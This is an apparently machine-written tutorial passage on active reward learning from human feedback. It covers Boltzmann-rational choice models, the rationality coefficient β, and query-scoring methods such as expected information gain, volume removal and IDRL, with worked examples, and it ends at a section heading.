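# Active reward learning: choosing which human feedback to request, and what a wrong rationality assumption does to the choice

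## How a system learns a reward from demonstrations, comparisons and stops

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does or answers. The system learns a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to behaviour the person wants more. A robot or a language model can then plan or train for high values of that function. In active reward learning, the system also chooses what kind of feedback to request, such as a demonstration ("show me") or a comparison ("which of these two is better?"), and what to ask about.

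Engineers often write the reward function by hand instead, but trade-offs and safety considerations are hard to put into numbers. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) warn in *MAVRL* that even small errors in those numbers can lead to unintended or unsafe behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a robot arm that must balance efficient motion against its distance from a person and from a table. An engineer who raises the weight on efficiency to smooth the motion in one environment may make the arm pass too close to the person in the next. In their case study, a hand-written reward that worked in two training environments still left many candidate reward functions possible, and these produced different motions in two new environments. One improved trajectory and one answer to a comparison then ruled out enough candidates that all the remaining ones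 produced the right motion in all four environments.

Reward learning started with demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought into AI in 2000, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Because people don't, researchers soon moved to models of a noisy demonstrator, then applied much the same models to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines how noisy the system should assume the person to be, which most of this work had settled by default. Any answer depends on what "noisy" means, which requires a formal definition.

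### Trajectories, posteriors and regret

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A trajectory ξ is the full sequence of states and actions in one piece of behaviour. The reward function r gives a number to each state-action pair, and the reward of a trajectory, r(ξ), is the sum of the rewards at each step.

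Ghosal and colleagues work mostly in a small world of this kind, a 10 by 10 grid of tiles. Each tile has one of four colours, the bottom-right corner is the goal, and transitions are slightly random (a noise level of 0.1). A reward function here is four numbers, one for each colour. The learner is not given these numbers, so it keeps a list of 1,000 candidate reward functions and assigns a probability to each. The probabilities before any feedback are the prior, and learning a reward means updating them with feedback to get the posterior.

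To judge the result, Ghosal and colleagues average the candidates under the posterior, compute the best behaviour for that average reward function, and measure what this behaviour earns under the true one. The shortfall is the regret. They normalise it like this:

Regret = 1 − (R(inferred) − R(random)) / (R(true) − R(random))

All three quantities measure true reward. R(inferred) is what the system earns when it optimises the learned reward function, R(true) is what it would earn if it optimised the true one, and R(random) is what random actions earn. Suppose the best possible behaviour earns 10, random actions earn 2 and the learned reward function leads to behaviour that earns 8. The regret is then 1 − (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. A regret of 0 means that the system earns as much as it would with the true reward function, and a regret of 1 means that it earns only as much as random actions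 would. Regret can exceed 1 if the learned reward function leads to behaviour that earns less than random actions.

Regret measures behaviour, so a reward function whose four numbers are quite wrong can have zero regret if it leads to the same paths as the true one. Ghosal and colleagues also compute the squared error between the learned and true numbers, which mostly follows the same trends as regret. Jeon and colleagues use the difference in true reward, without normalising it, and measure it in environments not used for learning.

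### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat both a demonstration and a press of the stop button as choices. In their formalism, reward-rational choice, every piece of feedback is an option that the person picked, more or less well, from a set of options. To use feedback as evidence about the reward, the learner needs a choice set C, which contains the options it supposes the person chose from, and a grounding function ψ, which links each option to a trajectory (or to a probability distribution over trajectories). The grounding function is needed because the reward function assigns numbers only to trajectories, not to button presses or to words such as "avoid the rug".

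| Feedback type | Choice set | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | the two trajectories on offer | the trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have shown | the trajectory itself |
| Stop | switch off, or do nothing | the trajectory up to the stop and then standing still, or the trajectory as planned |
| Physical correction | every push the person could have given | the planned trajectory, bent to pass through the new point |
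| Instruction in words | every instruction that makes sense in the task | a random pick among the trajectories that fit the words |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | the robot's trajectory, or the trajectory the person had expected |

Switching a robot off ends the episode, and a learner that treats the stop as a choice can also learn about the reward from it. The person could have let the robot continue, so the learner infers that standing still from that point on was probably better than whatever the robot was about to do. Because this inference is about the reward function, it still applies the next time the robot runs.

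The choice set is explicit in a comparison, where the person sees both options, but implicit in a demonstration. Nobody lists all the possible trajectories, and the learner relies on the person having searched among them. Jeon and colleagues note that this is convenient but risky, because the learner can assume the wrong set, a problem discussed in a later section.

Active learning adds a query, which fixes the choice set before the person answers. Ghosal and colleagues define the query as a starting state for a demonstration, a pair of trajectories for a comparison, and, for a stop, a planned trajectory that the person sees.

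### The Boltzmann model and where it comes from

A perfect chooser would always take the option with the highest reward. To allow for mistakes, Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the person's answer has nothing to do with the reward. As β grows, more and more of the probability falls on the best option. (Where the grounding function gives a distribution over trajectories, the expected reward takes the place of r.)

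Jeon and colleagues contribute one of several justifications for the exponential. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough and don't search for the best. Suppose the best option is worth r(max) and the person obtains r(max) − ε on average, where ε is the average shortfall. This average doesn't determine how often the person picks each option. If three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and the average is 0.75, the person might pick the best and the middle option half the time each, or the best three times in four and the worst otherwise.

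The principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, selects the most spread-out distribution that has the right average, on the ground that any other would build in some further assumption about the person. The calculation is short. Maximise the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c) subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the average reward is r(max) − ε. With a multiplier λ for the first constraint and β for the second, the derivative with respect to each p(c) vanishes when

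−log p(c) − 1 + λ + β · r(c) = 0

so that p(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(c)). The rationality coefficient is the multiplier on the average-reward constraint. In the example with three options it comes out at about 1.67, and the person picks the best option 61.6% of the time, the middle one 26.8% and the worst 11.6%.

Each shortfall ε has its own β, because the average reward rises steadily with β whenever the options differ at all. A shortfall near zero corresponds to a β that goes to infinity. A shortfall equal to that of random picking gives β = 0. If the person does worse than random, β turns negative, down to the extreme of someone who always takes the worst option. (The largest possible ε is therefore the best reward minus the worst; the paper prints the two terms the other way round.)

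The derivation shows which model to use when all we know about a person is their average shortfall, but it isn't evidence that people err this way. The model assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the reward they lose increases, and that nobody errs in the same direction every time. It also describes a lasting inability to maximise reward, rather than inexperience with a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this distinction and adds a separate assumption for people who are still learning, that their estimate of the reward converges to the truth over time.

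Even so, this is still the usual model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard account of human choice in learning from preferences, generally with a single fixed β. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) build directly on the 2020 formalism and use it to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops together.

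### From an answer to a posterior

The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of an answer if the reward function is known. The learner has the opposite problem, and Bayes' rule turns the one into the other:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The system multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

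β also sets how much weight each answer carries. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely at first. The first gives trajectory A a value of 1 and trajectory B a value of 0, and the second reverses these values. The person prefers A. With β = 1, this answer has a probability of 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second, so the first candidate's posterior probability rises to 73%. Three such answers in a row raise it to about 95%. If one of the three favors B instead, it cancels one of the others, and the probability is 73% again. With β = 0.1, the first answer would have raised the probability only to 52.5%, and with β = 10, to over 99.9%.

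It therefore helps to distinguish the true β, which describes the person, from the assumed β, which the learner puts into the formula. Bayes' rule can be applied even when the two differ.

Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers. Each answer contributes a Boltzmann term with its own choice set, grounding function and β. Baur and colleagues (2026) also use a product, but not every factor in it is a Boltzmann choice. Both methods assume that the answers are independent given the reward function, which would fail, for instance, if a person answered the second question to be consistent with the first.

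As β goes to infinity, the probabilities become constraints, and the learner discards every reward function under which another option would have been better than the one chosen. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a rug in it, where the reward depends on walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, that comparison rules out all the reward functions under which the rug is good. The learner finds out nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out the same reward functions, and also those under which the goal is bad, since the person could have gone somewhere else.

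In the coloured grid, the learner can do the Bayesian update exactly because it can go through all 1,000 candidate reward functions one by one. This is rarely possible in larger problems, where the denominator may include too many trajectories to enumerate and the candidates may be all the settings of a neural network. Some methods then look only for the single best-fitting reward function. Others, like that of Baur and colleagues, train a network to approximate the posterior.

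A learner that can compute these probabilities for answers it has seen can also compute them for answers it has not yet requested. It can therefore score a query before asking it, using the expected information gain, which is the subject of the next section.

### The three likelihoods

The likelihood of an answer is its probability under a given reward function and β. Each feedback type has its own formula for this likelihood.

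**Comparisons** are the simplest. With two trajectories A and B the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A preferred | r, β) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))), so only the difference between the two rewards matters.

**Emergency stops** come in more than one version. Ghosal and colleagues let the person see the whole planned trajectory and pick the moment at which it should end. The choice set is then all possible stopping times from 0 to T, and the probability of stopping at time t is

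P(t | ξ, r, β) = exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ₀:ₖ)), with k running from 0 to T

where ξ₀:ₜ is the part of the trajectory up to time t. Suppose a plan has four steps that earn 1, 1, −3 and 1. The running totals are 1, 2, −1 and 0. At β = 1 the person stops the robot after the second step, just before the loss, with a probability of 64%. Stopping after the first step has 24%, after the third 3%, and letting the plan run to its end 9%.

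In Jeon and colleagues' version, the person chooses only between stopping now and not stopping at all. If standing still earns nothing, a person considering a stop after the second step compares a total of 2 with a total of 0 and stops with a probability of 88%. The same button press is therefore somewhat different evidence in the two models. Baur and colleagues replace the Boltzmann choice for stops with a hazard model. In their model, the chance of an intervention at each moment rises with the value lost so far through the robot's poor actions, and a separate number λ expresses how unforgiving the person is.

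**Demonstrations** take the most work. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice from all possible trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues object that this breaks down when the world is partly random. If a move can go astray, nobody can choose a trajectory in advance, and the person has to react to wherever the last move led. They therefore split the demonstration into a chain of smaller choices, one action at a time, and multiply the probabilities:

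P(ξ | r, β) = Π exp(β · Q(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(sₜ, b)), with the product over all steps and each sum over all actions b

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting what comes afterwards. It has to look ahead, because a step onto a bad tile may be the right one if it leads somewhere good. Ghosal and colleagues use the "soft" version, which depends on the soft value V of the next state s′:

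Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = E[Qₜ(s, a) − log π(a | s)]

Here γ is the discount on later rewards and π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The average of −log π is the entropy of the person's next choice, so a state scores higher if it leaves the person several attractive actions.

A small example shows why that term is there, and also that something is off with it. At a fork, the left branch splits again into two paths while the right branch has only one. All three complete paths earn 1. A Boltzmann chooser over whole trajectories takes each path a third of the time, and so goes left with a probability of two thirds, whatever β is. Ordinary Q-values, which record only the best total still within reach, are equal on both sides and give 50%. Soft Q-values recover the two thirds, but only if the entropy term carries a factor of 1/β:

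Vₜ(s) = E[Qₜ(s, a) − (1/β) · log π(a | s)] = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Qₜ(s, a))

The formula in the paper omits this factor. The omission makes no difference at β = 1, but under the printed formula the person goes left 99.9% of the time at β = 10 and 51.7% of the time at β = 0.1, although no path is better than any other. With the factor included, no discounting and a deterministic environment, multiplying the probabilities of the step-by-step choices gives exactly the probability of choosing that trajectory from all trajectories at once. The two ways of modelling a demonstration therefore agree where both apply. Larian and colleagues avoid the issue by using ordinary Q-values, as do Baur and colleagues.

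### What a value of β means

The probability of picking the best option depends on β, the gap in reward and the number of other options. In the following table, one option has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 options | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 10 options | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.96% |
| 100 options | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

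When two options differ in reward by 1, a person with β = 0.1 picks the better one barely more often than chance, a person with β = 1 picks it about three times in four, and a person with β = 10 almost always picks it.

A person with β = 1 picks the better of two options 73% of the time, but the best of a hundred only 2.7% of the time. Each wrong option is still less likely than the right one by a factor of e (about 2.7), but there are now 99 wrong options. The person would need a β of about 5.6 to pick the best of the hundred as reliably as the better of two. The same β can therefore produce very different error rates, and a person with the same β in every feedback type can look competent at comparisons and hopeless at demonstrations.

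This matters most for demonstrations, because their choice sets are enormous. In the user study of Ghosal and colleagues, people steered with four arrow keys for up to 25 steps, which allows about 10¹⁵ sequences of key presses. If one key beat the other three by 1 at every step, a person with β = 1 would press the right key 48% of the time and get all 25 right about once in 120 million attempts. These odds overstate the problem, since real tasks have many nearly optimal trajectories and an imperfect demonstration can still be informative. But someone who is "equally rational" at demonstrations and comparisons, in the sense of having the same β for both, would still make many more mistakes in demonstrations.

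Most work nevertheless fixes the coefficient β in advance. Ghosal and colleagues found in 2022 that earlier papers either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose one value by rule of thumb for all feedback types. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations still need the designer to specify β. Such a preset value is a default β, while a fitted β is one the learner estimates from the person's own answers.

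### β and the units of reward

In the formulas for comparisons and stops, β always multiplies a reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. A person who gets 73% of comparisons right has β = 1 if the gap between the trajectories is 1 point, and β = 0.1 if the same gap counts as 10 points. Both descriptions fit any set of answers equally well, so β measures a person's rationality only once the scale of the reward is fixed.

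Ghosal and colleagues normalise the four colour rewards so that their squares add up to 1. Jeon and colleagues likewise restrict their candidates to the surface of a unit sphere. This does no harm, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Even with a normalised reward function, the reward gap between two trajectories can still vary widely. In the coloured grid, one colour may be worth 0.71 and another −0.71. If two trajectories differ in a single tile of these colours, their rewards are 1.41 apart, and a person with β = 1 picks the better one 80% of the time. If they differ in ten such tiles, the gap is 14.1, and the same person errs about once in 1.4 million comparisons. Longer trajectories allow larger gaps, so β = 1 can describe people of very different reliability in tasks of 25 and 250 steps, even if both tasks use unit-length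 rewards.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change a comparison between two trajectories of equal length, because both gain the same amount. It does change a choice among stopping times, because a later stop collects more of the added reward. In the four-step plan above, one extra point per step lowers the probability of a stop after the second step from 64% to 44%. So stops in this version provide information about whether going on is worth anything, which comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot provide.

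For demonstrations, the scale rule depends on which Q-values the model uses. It holds exactly for ordinary Q-values, which grow in proportion to the rewards, and for soft Q-values whose entropy term includes the factor of 1/β. It does not hold for the formula printed by Ghosal and colleagues, because the entropy term there does not scale with the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by ten and dividing β by ten therefore changes the probabilities. If their experiments follow the printed formula, β for demonstrations and β for comparisons are not quite the same quantity in that study, except at β = 1.

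Notation can also cause confusion. Some authors write α for the rationality coefficient, and others report its inverse, so that a large number means a careless person. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use β in both senses in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. In their Bradley-Terry formula, β is the rationality coefficient, which they take to be infinite in their baseline experiments. In their simulated feedback, β is the amount of noise they add.

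## Scoring the possible questions

Expected information gain is the amount by which a learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. The learner can compute it for every query within reach and then ask the best one. With a list of candidate reward functions, as in the coloured grid of Ghosal and colleagues, the procedure runs like this:

1. Take the current probabilities of the candidates.
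2. For each available query, use the likelihood formulas and an assumed β to predict how probable each answer is under each candidate.
3. Combine these predictions into one score for the query.
4. Ask the query with the highest score.
5. Update the probabilities of the candidates with the answer, and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the budget runs out, or when even the best query is worth less than the trouble of answering it.

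Scoring can only identify the best query in the pool, so the pool has to contain good ones. In the main experiments of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 random comparisons in advance and scored all of them each time they chose a query.

### A formula without posteriors

Write θ for a candidate reward function, x for a query and y for an answer. The learner's uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities, H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ). This is 0 bits if one candidate has all the probability, 1 bit for two equally likely candidates, and about 10 bits for 1,000 equally likely ones. Expected information gain is the average drop in this entropy:

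EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) · H(θ | y, x), with the sum running over the possible answers y

Computed this way, each query needs a separate Bayesian update for every answer the person might give. Ghosal and colleagues derive a form that avoids the updates. The average drop in entropy equals the average of log₂ [P(θ | y, x) / P(θ)] over reward functions and answers together. By Bayes' rule, P(θ | y, x) is P(y | x, θ) · P(θ) / P(y | x), so the prior cancels inside the logarithm:

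EIG(x) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(y | x, θ) · log₂ [P(y | x, θ) / P(y | x)], with the outer sum over θ and the inner sum over y

Here P(y | x) is the learner's overall prediction, the average of P(y | x, θ) over all candidates. Everything in the formula is now either a current probability or the likelihood of an answer. (The derivation assumes that the choice of query reveals nothing about the reward. That is safe, because the learner chooses the query using only what it already knows.)

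The inner sum gets harder to compute as the number of possible answers grows. A comparison has two, so with 1,000 candidates the learner adds up 2,000 terms. A stop during a 25-step plan has 26 possible times, giving 26,000 terms. A demonstration could be any of about 10¹⁵ sequences of key presses, which is too many to add up. Ghosal and colleagues therefore compute the sum exactly for comparisons and stops, but sample a small number of demonstrations for each pair of starting state and candidate. Drawing the samples is easy because the step-by-step model of a demonstration can also generate one. But the learner must still compute each sample's probability under all 1,000 candidates, because P(y | x) averages over them.

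Scoring demonstrations by sampling instead of exact sums also adds noise to the scores. A learner that always picks the starting state with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one whose score is too high by chance.

### One comparison by hand

Take the two equally likely candidates from the previous section, which rank trajectories A and B in opposite order with a gap of 1. With β = 1, the answer "A" has a probability of 73.1% under the first and 26.9% under the second, so the overall prediction P(y | x) is 50% for each answer. The two candidates are mirror images, so it is enough to compute the inner sum for the first:

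0.731 · log₂ (0.731 / 0.5) + 0.269 · log₂ (0.269 / 0.5) = 0.401 − 0.241 = 0.16 bits

The longer calculation gives the same result. The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After either answer, it assigns a probability of 73.1% to one candidate and 26.9% to the other, which leaves 0.84 bits.

| β | Probability of picking the better trajectory | Uncertainty left after the answer | Expected information gain |
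| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.840 bits | 0.160 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.001 bits | 0.999 bits |

The gain falls much faster than β does. For small β, the probability of picking the better trajectory is about ½ + β/4, and the entropy of a two-way choice with probability p falls short of 1 bit by about (2 / ln 2) · (p − ½)². Putting the two together gives

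EIG ≈ β² / (8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18 · β²

With more than two candidates, the right-hand side also contains the variance of the reward gap r(A) − r(B) across the candidates, as long as β times the gap stays small. So the best comparison for a very noisy person is the one whose reward gap the learner is most unsure about.

At low β, the predicted gain grows roughly with β², so an error in β causes a proportionally larger error in the gain. If the true β is 0.1 and the learner assumes 1, it predicts 0.16 bits from a comparison that would yield 0.0018 bits on average for a learner with the right β. The tenfold error in β makes the predicted gain 89 times too high. At higher β, the ceiling of 1 bit limits the error, and going from β = 1 to β = 10 raises the predicted gain only about sixfold. When all gaps are small, overestimating β inflates the predicted gain of every comparison by the same factor. This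 doesn't change their ranking, but it distorts any weighing of the gain against a cost or against another feedback type.

### Looking one question ahead

The procedure chooses each query as if it were the last. Bıyık and colleagues use this greedy approach because finding the best sequence of queries, each depending on the earlier answers, is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. For some scores, the greedy approach is provably close to the best possible. The proof requires that the expected value of a query never rises as answers come in, and information gain does not meet this condition.

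Suppose the learner assigns 99% probability to one candidate and 1% to the other, and the person picks the better trajectory 99% of the time (a β of about 4.6 for a gap of 1). Another comparison has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits. But if the answer goes against the favoured candidate, each candidate's probability becomes 50%, and a second comparison of the same kind has an expected gain of 0.92 bits.

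Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking a query from its gain and state, as a theorem, that the learner should stop if and only if the best difference is negative. In the example, a penalty equivalent to 0.07 bits per question would end the session at once. But a learner that asks once, and asks again only after a surprising answer, expects a gain of 0.078 bits and a total penalty of 0.071, so it would do slightly better than one that stops immediately. The rule can therefore stop too early, but it is still reasonable, since the loss here is tiny.

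### Questions that people cannot answer

Information gain has a second form that makes it easier to compare with its rivals:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ P(θ) · H(y | x, θ)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty the person would have when answering, averaged over the candidates. A good query therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. In the worked example at β = 1, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.84 bits.

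An older score, volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, has nothing that corresponds to the second term. The learner applies Bayes' rule without the final rescaling, so the products add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. Averaged over the answers, this comes to

VR(x) = 1 − Σ P(y | x)²

With two possible answers, the score is at most ½, and it reaches ½ whenever both answers are equally likely. The comparison in the worked example scores ½ at β = 0.1, 1 and 10, even though a person with β = 0.1 would answer almost at random.

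Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing a trajectory with itself, which is a useless query, also gets the highest possible score. Under information gain, the same query scores zero, the lowest possible. (Their printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging over reward functions, while the formula they compute averages first, but the result holds either way.) In their more realistic example, a self-driving car has to learn how fast to merge, given only that the right speed is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A choice between 24.9 and 25.1 splits the range in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart.

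In four simulated tasks, each repeated 100 times, the learner that used information gain found the reward faster than the one that used volume removal. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. Allowing "about equal" as an answer helped volume removal, because identical trajectories then no longer score best, but it still did worse than information gain.

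The simulated people answered according to the same choice model that the learner assumed, so its measure of question difficulty was correct by construction. The user study is better evidence on this point. Fifteen people answered questions about a driving task and an object-tossing task, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the final behaviour that came from information gain. The samples are small, but I see no reason in the design for them to favour either method.

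### Questions that matter for behaviour

Information gain counts every bit about the reward function equally, even though many bits don't affect what the system will do. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and can move only four steps. It doesn't know how the person rates the four items on the map. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the ratings of these two items cannot affect the choice. Questions about the apple and the corn are enough to find the best route, but a learner that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four items.

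Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), keeps a set of policies that might be optimal, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. To build the set, the learner repeatedly draws a reward function from the posterior and computes the best policy for it. The expected return G(π) of a policy π is the sum of the rewards of all states, each weighted by how often π visits it, so uncertainty about rewards becomes uncertainty about returns. The learner then chooses a query in two steps:

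1. Find the two policies π₁ and π₂ in the set for which the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) is most uncertain.
2. Ask the query with the highest expected information gain about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct target, the identity of the best policy. They rejected it because the learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy and would waste questions distinguishing between policies that earn almost the same reward.

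They tested IDRL in two simulated corridors, where a robot has to move to a goal and stop there. A simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. After 20 ratings the regret, which they do not normalise, was as follows:

| | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, set of policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

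Plain information gain did no better than random queries here because it spread its queries over the whole corridor, including parts that did not affect the policy. IDRL performed best, but it took about 40 hours of computing time rather than two or three.

The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. In a driving task, IDRL did only slightly better than information gain. On eight standard control tasks with a neural reward model and 1,400 simulated comparisons, it did best on average but worse than random queries in a few tasks, and it took about four times as long to run. Lindner and colleagues also concede that a learner that asks only about what matters in one environment may learn a reward function that generalises poorly to others.

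Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, take up this last problem. Their designer first chooses a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how well two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The learner then scores a query by the agreement it expects between two reward functions drawn at random from the posterior after the answer. One of the two stands in for the true reward function, which the learner doesn't know. This score, too, needs only current probabilities and likelihoods:

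S(x) = Σ E[P(y | x, θ) · P(y | x, θ′) · f(θ, θ′)] / P(y | x), with the sum over y and the average E over independent draws of θ and θ′

In the worked example, let f be 0 if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour and −1 if they don't. If the two candidates lead to different behaviour, the expected agreement is −0.5 before the question and −0.39 after it at β = 1. If both candidates instead rank some third trajectory C above A and B, the system will follow C in any case. Then f is always 0 and asking the question doesn't improve agreement, although the information gain is still 0.16 bits. A wrong β distorts both scores in a similar way. At β = 0.1 the improvement in agreement shrinks from 0.107 to 0.00125, again by a factor of more than 80.

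Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a candidate's posterior probability. Their experiments use three other choices of f. The first measures how well each of two reward functions predicts the answers of a person who holds the other. The second compares the Boltzmann distributions that the two functions produce over a fixed set of trajectories. The third is EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that cannot change the best policy.

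In all three experiments, the learner asked questions in one domain and was tested in another. In the first, it asked about artificial trajectories with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the target domain. In the second, it asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient and then had to apply the reward function to another model. In the third, it asked about comments in a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and was tested on a philosophy forum. The behaviour-based scores beat information gain in each experiment, by up to 85% according to the paper.

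The comments were real, but the people judging them were simulated, with random weights on features such as readability and sentiment. Ellis and colleagues also set β so that about 95% of the answers agreed with the reward function, which made the simulated people far more reliable than the noisy people for whom the choice of β matters most. A behaviour-based score can also use trajectories from the target domain, which information gain does not take into account. The results are therefore good evidence that the learner should be told where its reward function will be used, but weaker evidence about learning and acting in a single environment.

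### The worst remaining case

Every score so far is an average over the candidates, and an average can hide an unlikely reward function under which the system would do great harm. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work without probabilities. They turn each piece of feedback into a constraint and keep the feasible set, all the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. The learner then makes the decision d whose loss L is smallest in the worst case:

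U = min over d of the max over r in the feasible set of L(r, d)

They call U the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task at hand. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, cares about three kinds of item on a three-lane road, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories, the reward functions in the feasible set still gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner could not tell which policy Alice prefers. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. Most existing methods return an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, which could be off by as much as 1.64.

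U measures feedback that the learner already has, but it could also be used to score queries. For each possible answer to a query, the learner would remove the reward functions that the answer contradicts and recompute U. The query's score would be the largest U that any of its answers leaves, and the learner would ask the query with the lowest score. This works only if answers act as hard constraints. Under the Boltzmann model with a finite β, no answer brings a reward function's probability to zero, so the set of possible reward functions would never shrink. With hard constraints, however, a single mistaken answer can permanently remove the true reward function.

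### Scores for neural reward models

Computing information gain requires a list of candidates or a sample from the posterior. Either is manageable for a reward function with four or fifteen weights, but a neural network can have millions. The usual substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained separately on the same answers. The learner usually scores each pair of trajectories by how much the networks disagree about which one wins, and asks about the pair with the highest score. If the score counts only the predicted winner, it has the same weakness as volume removal. It would reach its maximum even if half the networks rated 24.9 miles per hour only slightly above 25.1 and the other half did the reverse.

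Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make information gain itself affordable for neural networks. A Gaussian posterior over all the parameters would need a covariance matrix with one entry for every pair of them, or 10 billion entries for a network with 100,000 parameters. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks the uncertainty in far fewer dimensions:

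1. Train the network on a small set of answered comparisons, and record its parameters along the way.
2. Find the few directions in which the parameters moved most. With 100 directions, the covariance matrix has only 10,000 entries.
3. After each new answer, update a Gaussian posterior over positions along these directions with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble trains every network again on all the answers so far.
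4. Draw positions from this posterior, turn each into a full network, and compute the expected information gain of every pair in the pool.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four established ways of tracking uncertainty in neural networks, on two collections of recorded control tasks, D4RL and V-D4RL. It needed no more answers than the alternatives, and its probabilities were at least as well calibrated. Policies trained on the resulting reward functions were competitive with those from the other methods. Its clearest advantage was speed. It ran much faster, and its running time grew more slowly with the size of the network and the number of samples. Speed matters when a person is waiting for the next question. In one of the 2020 user studies by Bıyık and colleagues, each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

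The networks that PreferenceEKF samples differ only along the few directions from step 2. If two trajectories differ in a way that none of these directions affects, the sampled networks all make the same prediction, and the query gets a score of zero no matter how little the learner knows about it.

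## Choosing between a demonstration and a comparison

Expected information gain is measured in bits for every feedback type, so a learner can use it to choose both the type of feedback and what to ask about. The learner scores the best available demonstration and the best available comparison, then requests whichever scores higher. For now, we assume that the learner knows the person's true β.

A comparison has two possible answers, so it yields at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration may be any of a huge number of trajectories, so the information it can yield is limited only by the learner's total uncertainty about the reward function. This suggests requesting demonstrations first, to get a rough idea of the reward function, and comparisons later, to settle the details. Jeon and colleagues cite two earlier systems, one for Atari games and one for robot motion planning, whose designers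 fixed this order by hand.

### Demonstrations first, if nobody makes mistakes

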